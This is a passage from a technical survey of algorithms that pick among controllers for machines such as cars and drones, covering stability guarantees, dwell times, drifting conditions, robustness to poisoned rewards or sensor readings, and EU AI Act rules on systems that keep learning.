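Exp3-ISS excludes controllers that settle slowly because its limit on the deviation decays exponentially. Kim and Lavaei replace the exponential, *aρ*ᵗ, with any known function that falls to zero. In one test they use 10/*t*, capped at 1, which doesn't require the deviation to shrink in the first ten steps and allows it 100 steps to fall to a tenth. A limit of 0.9ᵗ allows only 22. Like Exp3-ISS, the method, published in October 2024, covers unknown nonlinear machines whose full state the selector can observe, and it needs at least one stabilising candidate.

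A slow controller must run longer before its performance can be judged, so the batches lengthen over the run. Longer batches also improve long-run stability because, in the theorem of Li and colleagues, each new batch adds to the possible deviation. With *a* = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the bound on the long-run average deviation is about 2.8 times the allowance for disturbances when batches last 17 steps, but only 1.02 times when they last 1,000. Kim and Lavaei prove that, if the batches keep getting longer, the average deviation eventually stays within the allowance that a stabilising controller would have had from the start.

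However, longer batches accumulate more cost while the state is large, and a few extreme costs can distort all later choices. The algorithm therefore lowers its learning rate when the deviation is large. If the deviation is eight times its starting value, a squared cost is 64 times as high, and the learning rate falls by roughly the same factor. The selector also clears its cost totals whenever the deviation moves to a different order of magnitude, so a controller's total is less likely to stay high because the system was already in a bad state when that controller took over.

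With this change, the exponential term in the regret bound shrinks as the number of steps grows, instead of staying constant. The peak deviation doesn't shrink in the same way, because *m* bad controllers can still run one after another. Kim and Lavaei cite a 2021 lower bound by Xinyi Chen and Elad Hazan, which shows that some exponential penalty is unavoidable for linear machines when nobody knows how to stabilise the machine.

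In the test with 53 bad controllers, the new method had lower regret than Exp3-ISS and kept the state smaller. In a second test, a selector had to balance a ball on a tilting beam. Using only longer batches or only the variable learning rate did not always stabilise the system, but using both did. Kim and Lavaei leave explicit safety limits, such as a maximum distance the ball may roll, to future work.

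### Finding the controller that matches the machine

The method in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (March 2026) drops the requirement to observe the full state. The sensors may, for example, measure a drone's position but not its speed. But the method assumes much more about the machine. The machine must be linear, and the engineer must have a list of *N* models that includes the true one, each with a linear controller that works well for it. The method tries to find the controller paired with the true model.

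The selector runs each controller for an episode of fixed length and adds a small random test signal to its commands. From the first few measurements, it estimates the state that the controller inherited. It can then subtract the effect of this state from the rest of the episode, which removes the unfairness that misled Exp3. Two tests produce a score:

- If the last measurement is far from what the controller's own model predicts, the controller is probably destabilising the machine.
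- If the machine responds to the test signal differently from the model, the controller probably belongs to another model.

For the next episode, the selector picks the controller with the best average score plus a bonus for having run rarely, as in the optimistic rule. At the end it commits to the controller it has used most. With high probability this is the right one after a number of steps of order

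$$N\log^2N$$

An earlier method by the same researchers needed on the order of *N*² steps. For 81 controllers, ignoring constants, the newer method reduces this from about 6,600 steps to about 1,600.

The first test is guaranteed only to detect a destabilising controller with at least 40% probability per episode, so such a controller may pass three times in a row in up to 22% of cases. The bound on the early deviation is therefore still exponential, with an exponent of order *N* log *N*. The paper argues that this worst case would be extremely rare in practice, because all the bad controllers would have to run consecutively while the selection rule strongly favours the right one.

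In a simulation with 21 models, the new method caused a smaller initial deviation than a classical supervisor. The paper attributes this mainly to an extra rule that ended an episode as soon as the first test failed. The rule is sensible, but because of it the result shows little about the selection method itself.

| Method | Machine | What the engineer must have | Main guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
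| Exp3-ISS, by Li and colleagues | Unknown, may be nonlinear, full state observed | At least one stabilising controller with a known exponential limit | Finite total growth and shrinking average regret |
| Longer batches, by Kim and Lavaei | Unknown, may be nonlinear, full state observed | At least one stabilising controller with a known limit, which may fall slowly | Average deviation within the allowance in the long run |
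| *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* | Linear, state partly observed | A list of models that contains the true one | Right controller after order *N* log² *N* steps |
| *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* | Known, may be nonlinear, full state observed | Only stabilising controllers, with known constants | Bounded state and regret of order √(*T* log *N*) |

### Switching between good controllers

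Even if every candidate stabilises the machine, switching between them can make it unstable. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, *p* and *q*, which should both be zero. At each step, controller A halves both numbers and adds twice the old *q* to *p*. Controller B halves both and adds twice the old *p* to *q*. Each controller on its own brings the state to zero. The table shows the larger of the two numbers when both start at 1.

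| Steps | A or B alone | Switching at every step | Switching every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 23.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 2,127 | 0.41 |

Each controller temporarily increases one of the two numbers before it brings both down. If the selector switches at every step, the other controller starts from this increase and leaves the first with an even larger one. With five steps between switches, the number has time to fall again.

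This is why control engineers set a minimum holding time, or dwell time, during which the selector may not switch again. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, where all candidates satisfy the decaying limit, any holding time longer than log *a*/log(1/ρ) keeps the state bounded. With *a* = 2 and ρ = 0.9, that is 7 steps, fewer than the 17 that Exp3-ISS needs. The bound on the state is

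$$a\,\|x_0\|+\Big(\frac{a}{1-a\rho^{\tau}}+1\Big)\beta w$$

With a holding time of 7 steps, the factor multiplying the disturbance allowance βw is 47, because the guaranteed reduction per holding period is barely 4%. With 17 steps, the factor falls to 4. The shortest permitted holding time may therefore be a poor choice for a machine that operates close to obstacles.

The selector in the same paper also avoids switches that its learning rule doesn't require. If the rule lowers the probability of the current controller from 50% to 45%, the selector drops it with a probability of 10% and otherwise keeps it. Each controller is still tentatively chosen with the probability the rule assigns it, but the selector switches far less often than if it drew a new controller at every step.

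A holding time can also apply on average, so that a few quick switches are acceptable if longer intervals make up for them. Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort (2022), in *Learn and Control while Switching*, study this for linear machines that switch between sets of motors or other actuators, for instance to bypass a broken one. In their regret bound, every switch adds a term of order √*T*. Some owners still want to switch often to make it harder for an attacker to work out how the machine operates, so the holding time should be no longer than stability requires.

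A holding time makes the selector slower to react. If a car's selector makes 20 decisions per second, 17 steps last 0.85 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 17 metres in that time under a controller that the selector might otherwise have replaced. This delay is too long in an emergency, so the switch to the fallback controller should be exempt from the holding time.

The fallback must then run long enough to undo any growth in the deviation under the interrupted controller. If both controllers satisfy the decaying limit with *a* = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the deviation may double under the interrupted controller and double again under the fallback before it shrinks. Ignoring disturbances, the deviation is below its original value after 14 steps under the fallback. An engineer could make 14 steps the minimum time before the fallback hands back control.

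### Learning from whole runs and switching during them

The driving selector of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues learned from simulated runs that each used one controller throughout, but it can switch controllers at every step. Those runs do not show whether one controller can take over from another in the middle of a bend.

Suppose controller B violates the specification in 4% of wet runs when it drives from the start and so determines the car's position in its lane throughout. If controller A drives first and lets the car drift half a metre to the side, B has to take over from a position it rarely reaches on its own. Its risk of violating the specification after the switch could be 4% or 40%. More runs with B driving from the start would make the 4% estimate more precise but would not measure the risk after the switch.

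The problem is worse because a selector tends to switch when the current controller looks risky, rather than at random, so the next controller often takes over in a state that is already difficult. Training runs under a single good controller contain few such states.

A similar mismatch arises in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*. The selector computes the loss each controller would have incurred if it had run from the beginning, but the actual loss after a switch is different because the previous controller left the machine in a different state. The proof adds a penalty for every switch, which it can bound because, under each controller, two runs from different states approach each other exponentially fast. To apply the same argument to a neural driving controller, engineers would have to establish something similar for all the states in which handovers occur.

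The driving tests include the effects of switching, because the selector could change controllers during the test runs. Any violations caused by bad handovers lowered the measured success rates. But the risk estimate used to decide when to call the fallback controller does not account for these violations.

One remedy is to simulate handovers during training. The simulator could run one controller for a random number of steps, switch to another, and record whether a violation follows. Fifteen controllers form 210 ordered pairs, so 140 contexts give 29,400 combinations, compared with 2,100 without handovers. Adding the car's speed, heading and distance from the lane centre to the context would probably require less computation. The next controller starts from this physical state, so the selector would not need a record of which controller produced it, unless the controllers keep a memory of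 their own. The selector could then also learn that a controller is generally safe on a wet road but should not take over when the car is already close to the edge.

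## Changing conditions, controllers that keep learning, and manipulated data

A selector's record of past runs is useful only while it predicts the next run. It stops being predictive when the tyres wear down, an engineer retrains one of the controllers, or somebody tampers with a sensor. A long record can then do harm, because the selector needs a lot of new evidence to outweigh it.

### Forgetting old evidence

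In the two-controller example, A violates the specification in 1% of dry runs and B in 8%. Suppose the selector has recorded 1,000 dry runs with A, including 10 violations. Then the tyres wear down and A's risk rises to 20%, while B steers more gently and stays at 8%. If the selector weighs all runs equally, it keeps using A until A's average passes 8%. That takes about 580 more runs, with about 117 violations, whereas B would have had about 47 in the same number of runs.

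One remedy is to give old outcomes less weight. If A's earlier outcomes lose 1% of their weight with each new run, A's average passes 8% after about 46 runs and 9 violations. However, the weights never add up to more than 100 runs, and 100 runs without a violation only show that the risk is below about 3%. The selector can therefore never show that the risk is below 0.1%, which takes 3,000 runs without a violation. If the weights shrink a tenth as fast, the selector can show that the risk is below about 0.3%, but it needs about 310 runs to drop A.

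Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, combine forgetting with Thompson sampling to choose among flight policies for a simulated drone. For each policy, the selector keeps a count of successes *S* and a count of failures *F*. At every step it multiplies all the counts by a discount γ, then adds the newest outcome to the policy it has just used. For an unused policy, the estimated success rate μ = *S*/(*S* + *F*) stays the same, but its variance grows to

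$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\gamma(S+F)+1}$$

The wider distribution produces more high draws, so the selector eventually tries the policy again. Panda and Guo set γ to 0.8. At that value, the standard deviation of the estimate for a policy with 19 successes and 1 failure grows from 4.8 to 12.3 percentage points after ten steps without use.

The same mechanism also brings back policies that were rightly dropped. At this discount, after twenty steps, twenty recorded failures together count for less than a quarter of one failure, and the selector treats the policy almost as if it had never run. This may be acceptable if a failure causes a detour, but not if it causes a crash.

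### Detecting a change and starting again

A selector can also keep its full record until it detects a change. For example, it could raise an alarm when a controller violates the specification three times within a block of 50 runs. If A's risk jumps from 1% to 20%, the alarm comes after about 15 runs on average. If the risk rises only to 3%, the alarm goes off in 19% of blocks, so detection takes about 260 runs. Even if the risk stays at 1%, 1.4% of blocks trigger an alarm. The test also covers only the controllers in use, so it can't detect when an unused controller has become the best.

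The dynamic-batch algorithm of Kim and Lavaei clears its cost totals when the deviation from the target changes by a large amount, instead of counting violations. They also give a version for machines whose dynamics or set of controllers change, either at known times or when a controller fails its stability test. After a reset, every remaining controller is again equally likely to be selected. Between resets, the selector tends to keep its current controller, which avoids needless switches.

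Let *N* be the number of controllers, *m* the number that destabilise the machine, and *d* the cost of one switch. For controllers that settle quickly enough, the regret of this version after *T* steps, including switching costs, is at most of order

$$T^{2/3}\,\big(N(m+1)\,d\big)^{1/3}$$

ignoring logarithms. The comparison is with a sequence of good controllers that may change at every reset, which is a more suitable standard for a changing machine than the best single controller. However, the bound covers only a limited number of changes, of order *m*, and *T* may have to be exponentially large in *m* before it applies.

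The trigger can also miss changes that matter. If a controller starts to use twice as much energy but keeps the drone equally close to its target, the deviation stays the same and no reset follows. Clearing the cost totals also doesn't bring back discarded controllers. If the selector discarded a controller because the ground was icy, that controller remains excluded after the ice melts, unless an engineer supplies a new set.

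The selector must also explore again after each reset. If every reset repeats the 200 trial runs of the earlier example, with their 11.5 extra violations, resetting every month adds about 138 violations a year. Under a 1% limit on the risk of each decision, a controller that could previously be used without restriction would be limited to 0.9% of decisions after a reset. Even if it never failed, it would need about 1,700 more decisions to return to unrestricted use.

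### Controllers that are still in training

When the controllers are still learning, the selector's choices affect how good they become. Suppose controller X starts with a 30% risk and would reach 1% after 500 training runs, while controller Y has finished training and stays at 5%. Early on, Y looks much better. If the selector therefore gives X only one run in a hundred, X will finish training only after the two controllers have made 50,000 runs between them.

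Pacchiano, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*, study this problem for bandit algorithms. A master algorithm picks one of several learners in each round, and only that learner acts and updates itself. If a learner has regret *U*(*T*) when it runs alone for *T* rounds, its regret when chosen with probability *p* is roughly

$$\frac{1}{p}\,U(pT)$$

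The learner learns from only *pT* rounds, and each of its decisions counts for about 1/*p* rounds. If *U* grows as √*T*, a learner that gets 1% of the rounds has ten times the regret it would have if it ran alone.

This calculation works only if the learner's performance does not get worse between updates. Many algorithms guarantee a low total regret but may still make a very poor choice in any particular round, and a learner that pauses at such a moment would repeat that choice until the master selects it again. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore add a smoothing step. Each time the master selects a learner, the learner acts twice:

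1. It acts with its current policy and learns from the result.
2. It picks one of its policies so far at random and acts with that one. The master sees only this second result.

After *s* updates, the expected regret of the second action is at most about *U*(*s*)/*s*, the average so far. This limit falls steadily even if the newest policy is erratic. The second actions add regret, at most roughly log *s* times that of the first actions.

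On a real machine, smoothing would mean deliberately driving with outdated controllers. After 1,000 updates, a tenth of the second actions come from the first 100 versions of the controller. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road an engineer would want to exclude the early versions. The proof would then no longer apply as it stands.

### Limits on choosing between learners

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that a master cannot always keep the low regret of its best learner. In their example, one learner makes no mistakes, but the master's regret is of order √*T*, apart from a logarithmic factor. The other learner improves over time, and its gap to the first shrinks like 1/(√*t* log *t*). After 10,000 rounds, the gap is about 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take on the order of 850,000 rounds, and by then the gap would be much smaller. The master therefore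 always has some chance of preferring the wrong learner.

This result is less worrying for safety than it sounds, because the master is unable to tell the learners apart only when they are almost equally good. The paper's other lower bound matters more. If the best learner's regret grows like *T* to the power of *x*, and the master is given neither *x* nor the best achievable reward, the master's regret can grow with a higher power of *T*. A learner with poor results may be about to improve or may have reached its limit, and the master cannot tell which without giving it more rounds.

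Setting the learning rate of CORRAL, the master algorithm with the best guarantee, therefore requires knowing the best learner's regret in advance. If that regret is *c*√*T* and *c* is known, CORRAL's regret is of the same order. The bound rises to order *c*²√*T* when *c* is unknown, which is ten times as large for a *c* of 10. In a run of a million rounds with *c* above 10, a simpler master that gives every learner a minimum share of rounds then has a better bound, but it keeps giving a dangerous learner its share too. Nobody has a proven value of *c* for a neural network that is learning to drive, so an engineer would have to guess it.

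A related problem is that a safety record describes earlier versions of the controller, and retraining can make a controller worse. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) notes that naive retraining against attacks can reduce performance, partly because networks forget what they learned before. If an engineer updates a controller every 500 runs, no version's own runs can show that its risk is below about 0.6%, even if there are no violations. To claim a lower risk, the engineer has to assume that the versions behave alike, or test each new one in a simulator first. The cautious approach is to treat every updated controller as one that has never run.

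### Altered outcomes

Tampering can exploit the fact that a selector learns only from the controllers it uses. Take the optimistic rule, with controller B at a 4% risk and a bad controller at 20%. An attacker reports a violation after every run with B. The selector then sees the same data as if B always failed, so its own guarantee limits how often it will use B. With a gap of 0.8 between the two apparent rewards, a million runs include at most

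$$\frac{8\ln 10^6}{0.8^2}\approx 173$$

runs with B. The attacker alters at most 173 outcomes in a million, and the bad controller drives almost all the rest, causing about 160,000 additional violations. The number of outcomes to alter grows only with the logarithm of *T*. A faulty lane detector that reports violations whenever B is driving would have the same effect.

A selector can protect itself if it knows that at most *C* outcomes are false. These can shift an average over *n* runs by at most *C*/*n*, so it uses the wider bound

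$$\bar r_c+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_c}}+\frac{C}{n_c}$$

With *C* at 173, the bad controller runs at most about 8,100 times in a million, causing about 1,300 more violations than B would have. The limit was 4,300 runs without an attack or an allowance for false outcomes. In general, the allowance adds a term proportional to *C* to the regret. No algorithm can avoid such a term, because an attacker can replace the first *C* outcomes with coin tosses, and the selector can learn nothing from those runs. If the attacker can alter a fixed share of all outcomes, the regret may therefore grow as fast as the number of runs.

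Training can also make a learner more robust, though without a guarantee of this kind. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trained a neural-network learner for bandit problems alongside attackers that altered its rewards. The trained learner coped with several kinds of attack, including some absent from its training. Attackers that adapted to the learner remained stronger than those that did not. Training against adaptive attackers made the learner more robust to them but slightly less robust to non-adaptive ones.

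### Altered context

If somebody makes the rain sensor report a dry road when the road is wet, the selector in the example puts A in charge. The risk is then 20%, compared with 4% under B, although both controllers work as designed and all the risk estimates are correct. A fallback controller doesn't help, because the decision to call it depends on the same false reading. With a tolerance of 2% and a correct reading, the selector would have called the fallback. Instead, it looks up A's risk on a dry road, finds 1%, and leaves A in charge. A separate check on each command could still catch the danger if it uses other sensors.

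False contexts also corrupt the data that a selector keeps learning from. Suppose half of all runs are on wet roads and an attacker makes a tenth of those, only one run in twenty overall, appear dry. About 9% of the runs that the selector counts as dry are then wet, and A's estimated risk on dry roads rises from 1% to 2.7%. That is above the tolerance, so the fallback controller takes over on all dry roads as well.

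The timing of an attack matters more than its frequency. *Learning to Attack* (2026) tests attacks on a contextual bandit designed to resist manipulation, using data from the review site Yelp. Attacking the context in 200 of 5,000 rounds caused a regret of 673, or 93% of the 721 caused by attacking every round. When the attacker chose the 200 rounds at random, the regret was only 289. These figures concern recommendations, so they do not show how much harm the same attack would do to a car. But they suggest that infrequent manipulation is not necessarily low-risk.

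### Choosing among policies as a defence

Choosing among policies can also protect against false sensor readings if different policies cope with different attacks. A policy trained for the strongest possible attack tends to be overly cautious when there is no attack. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng et al., 2024) therefore trains several policies and uses Exp3 to choose one at the start of each run. The attacker can change the policy's observations within a fixed limit, but cannot alter the reward the selector learns from.

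The set should contain no dominated policy, meaning one that some mixture of the others matches or beats against every attacker. The training program builds the set by repeatedly looking for a new policy and an attacker against which that policy does much better than the existing ones. In the main tests, the researchers ran a final set of five policies on four simulated robots and compared it with three fixed policies trained to resist attacks. The table shows the average reward without an attack and under the strongest attack tested.

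| Simulated robot | No attack, best fixed policy | No attack, selection | Strongest attack, best fixed policy | Strongest attack, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| Halfcheetah | 6,289 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

Under the strongest attack, selection more than doubled the reward for Walker2d but raised it by only 3% for Halfcheetah, where results varied widely between runs. Under one weaker attack on Halfcheetah, a fixed policy did better. Walker2d also gained about 50% without any attack, so part of its improvement probably comes from better policies rather than from choosing among them. Selection also outperformed the fixed policies when the attack on Ant started and stopped during the test. Training took about twice as long as it did for the compared methods.

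The theory is less encouraging about speed. For *K* policies and *T* runs, the average regret is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}$$

where *H* is the highest possible reward in a run. With five policies and 800 runs, this is 20% of *H*. In the tests, the selector found the best policy within 800 runs, which is fast for a simulator. Belaire and colleagues object that this approach is impractical for self-driving cars, because a car cannot wait until after a catastrophe to adapt. Their own method uses a single policy that considers, at every step, which true states could lie behind the reading it receives.

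This objection is convincing for attacks that can cause a crash in a single run. Selection is more useful against attacks that waste time or energy, or when the learning takes place in simulation. The bound also compares the selector only with the policies in its set. Liu, Deng and colleagues construct a problem with just two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies, where H is the number of steps in a run, falls short by at least a quarter against some attacker. For runs of 20 steps, 2ᴴ is more than a million. The problems in their experiments were much easier, and three policies were enough to beat the methods they were compared with.

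Panda and Guo's drone can change policy during a flight. It has one ordinary policy and four that were trained with an adversary controlling between 10% and 40% of each action. No single policy was best at every attack strength. To judge a policy, the selector uses neural networks that estimate how far false readings shift the value of the policy's actions. The policy with the smallest shift is most likely to count as successful. This gives quicker feedback than waiting for a collision, but it relies on the networks' estimates being accurate under attack.

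In simulated flights among several moving obstacles, the drone had about 5% more conflict-free flights than with one robust training method and about 10% more than with another. Compared with ordinary Thompson sampling, discounting made little difference to total reward but produced more conflict-free flights. The improvement is useful but modest, and conflicts still occurred.

Panda and Guo also make two theoretical claims, but neither holds, so the case for their method depends on the simulations. The first claim is that the drone's performance keeps improving under unfamiliar attacks. The proof differentiates both sides of an inequality, which is invalid, and a bounded reward cannot keep rising at a positive rate forever. The second claim is that the selector eventually picks the best policy with certainty. With a discount of 0.8, the selector never has more evidence than about five recent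 outcomes provide, so it will keep picking other policies some of the time.

### Freezing the selector or letting it update

An engineer can avoid some of these problems by freezing the risk estimates before deployment, as Luque-Cerpa and colleagues do in the driving tests. The table compares this approach with a selector that keeps learning.

| Event | Frozen selector | Updating selector |
|---|---|---|
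| Conditions change | Keeps using outdated estimates | Adapts after some further violations |
| Somebody alters outcomes | Choices stay the same | Later choices may become worse |
| Somebody alters the context | Picks the wrong controller in those runs | Does the same, and may learn false risks |
| An engineer retrains a controller | Needs new estimates from tests | Can learn them, at the cost of trial runs |

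Suppose the car makes 10,000 dry runs, and an updating selector tries B in 1% of them in case conditions have changed. If A's risk stays at 1%, these trials cause only about 7 additional violations. If A's risk rises to 20% at the start, a frozen selector causes about 2,000 violations, while an updating selector with the faster forgetting described above causes about 820. But if an attacker makes A look worse than B while A's actual risk is still 1%, the updating selector switches to B and causes about 800 violations, compared with 100 for the frozen selector.

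The choice therefore depends on whether a change in the surroundings or a false outcome is more dangerous. An engineer can also combine the two approaches by freezing the selector on the machine, collecting its data, and testing an updated version before release. Alternatively, the engineer can let the selector raise its risk estimates on its own but require a review before it lowers them. An attacker who alters outcomes could then push the selector towards the fallback controller or another controller that was already within the tolerance, but could not make a dangerous controller look safe. This rule doesn't protect against a false context.

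The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also has rules for systems that keep learning after sale. If such a system is high-risk, Article 15(4) requires its provider to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A selector has this kind of feedback loop, since its choices determine which controllers it collects data about. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. Changes through continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the initial assessment. This would favour a selector that may adjust its estimates within documented limits over one that may add untested controllers.

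Cars and drones mostly fall outside these provisions, because the Act leaves them to EU rules on vehicles and aviation. The EU must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new technical rules in those fields, but the requirements do not bind manufacturers directly. An artificial pancreas is a medical device, so the Act can apply to it directly. The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products of this kind start on 2 August 2028.
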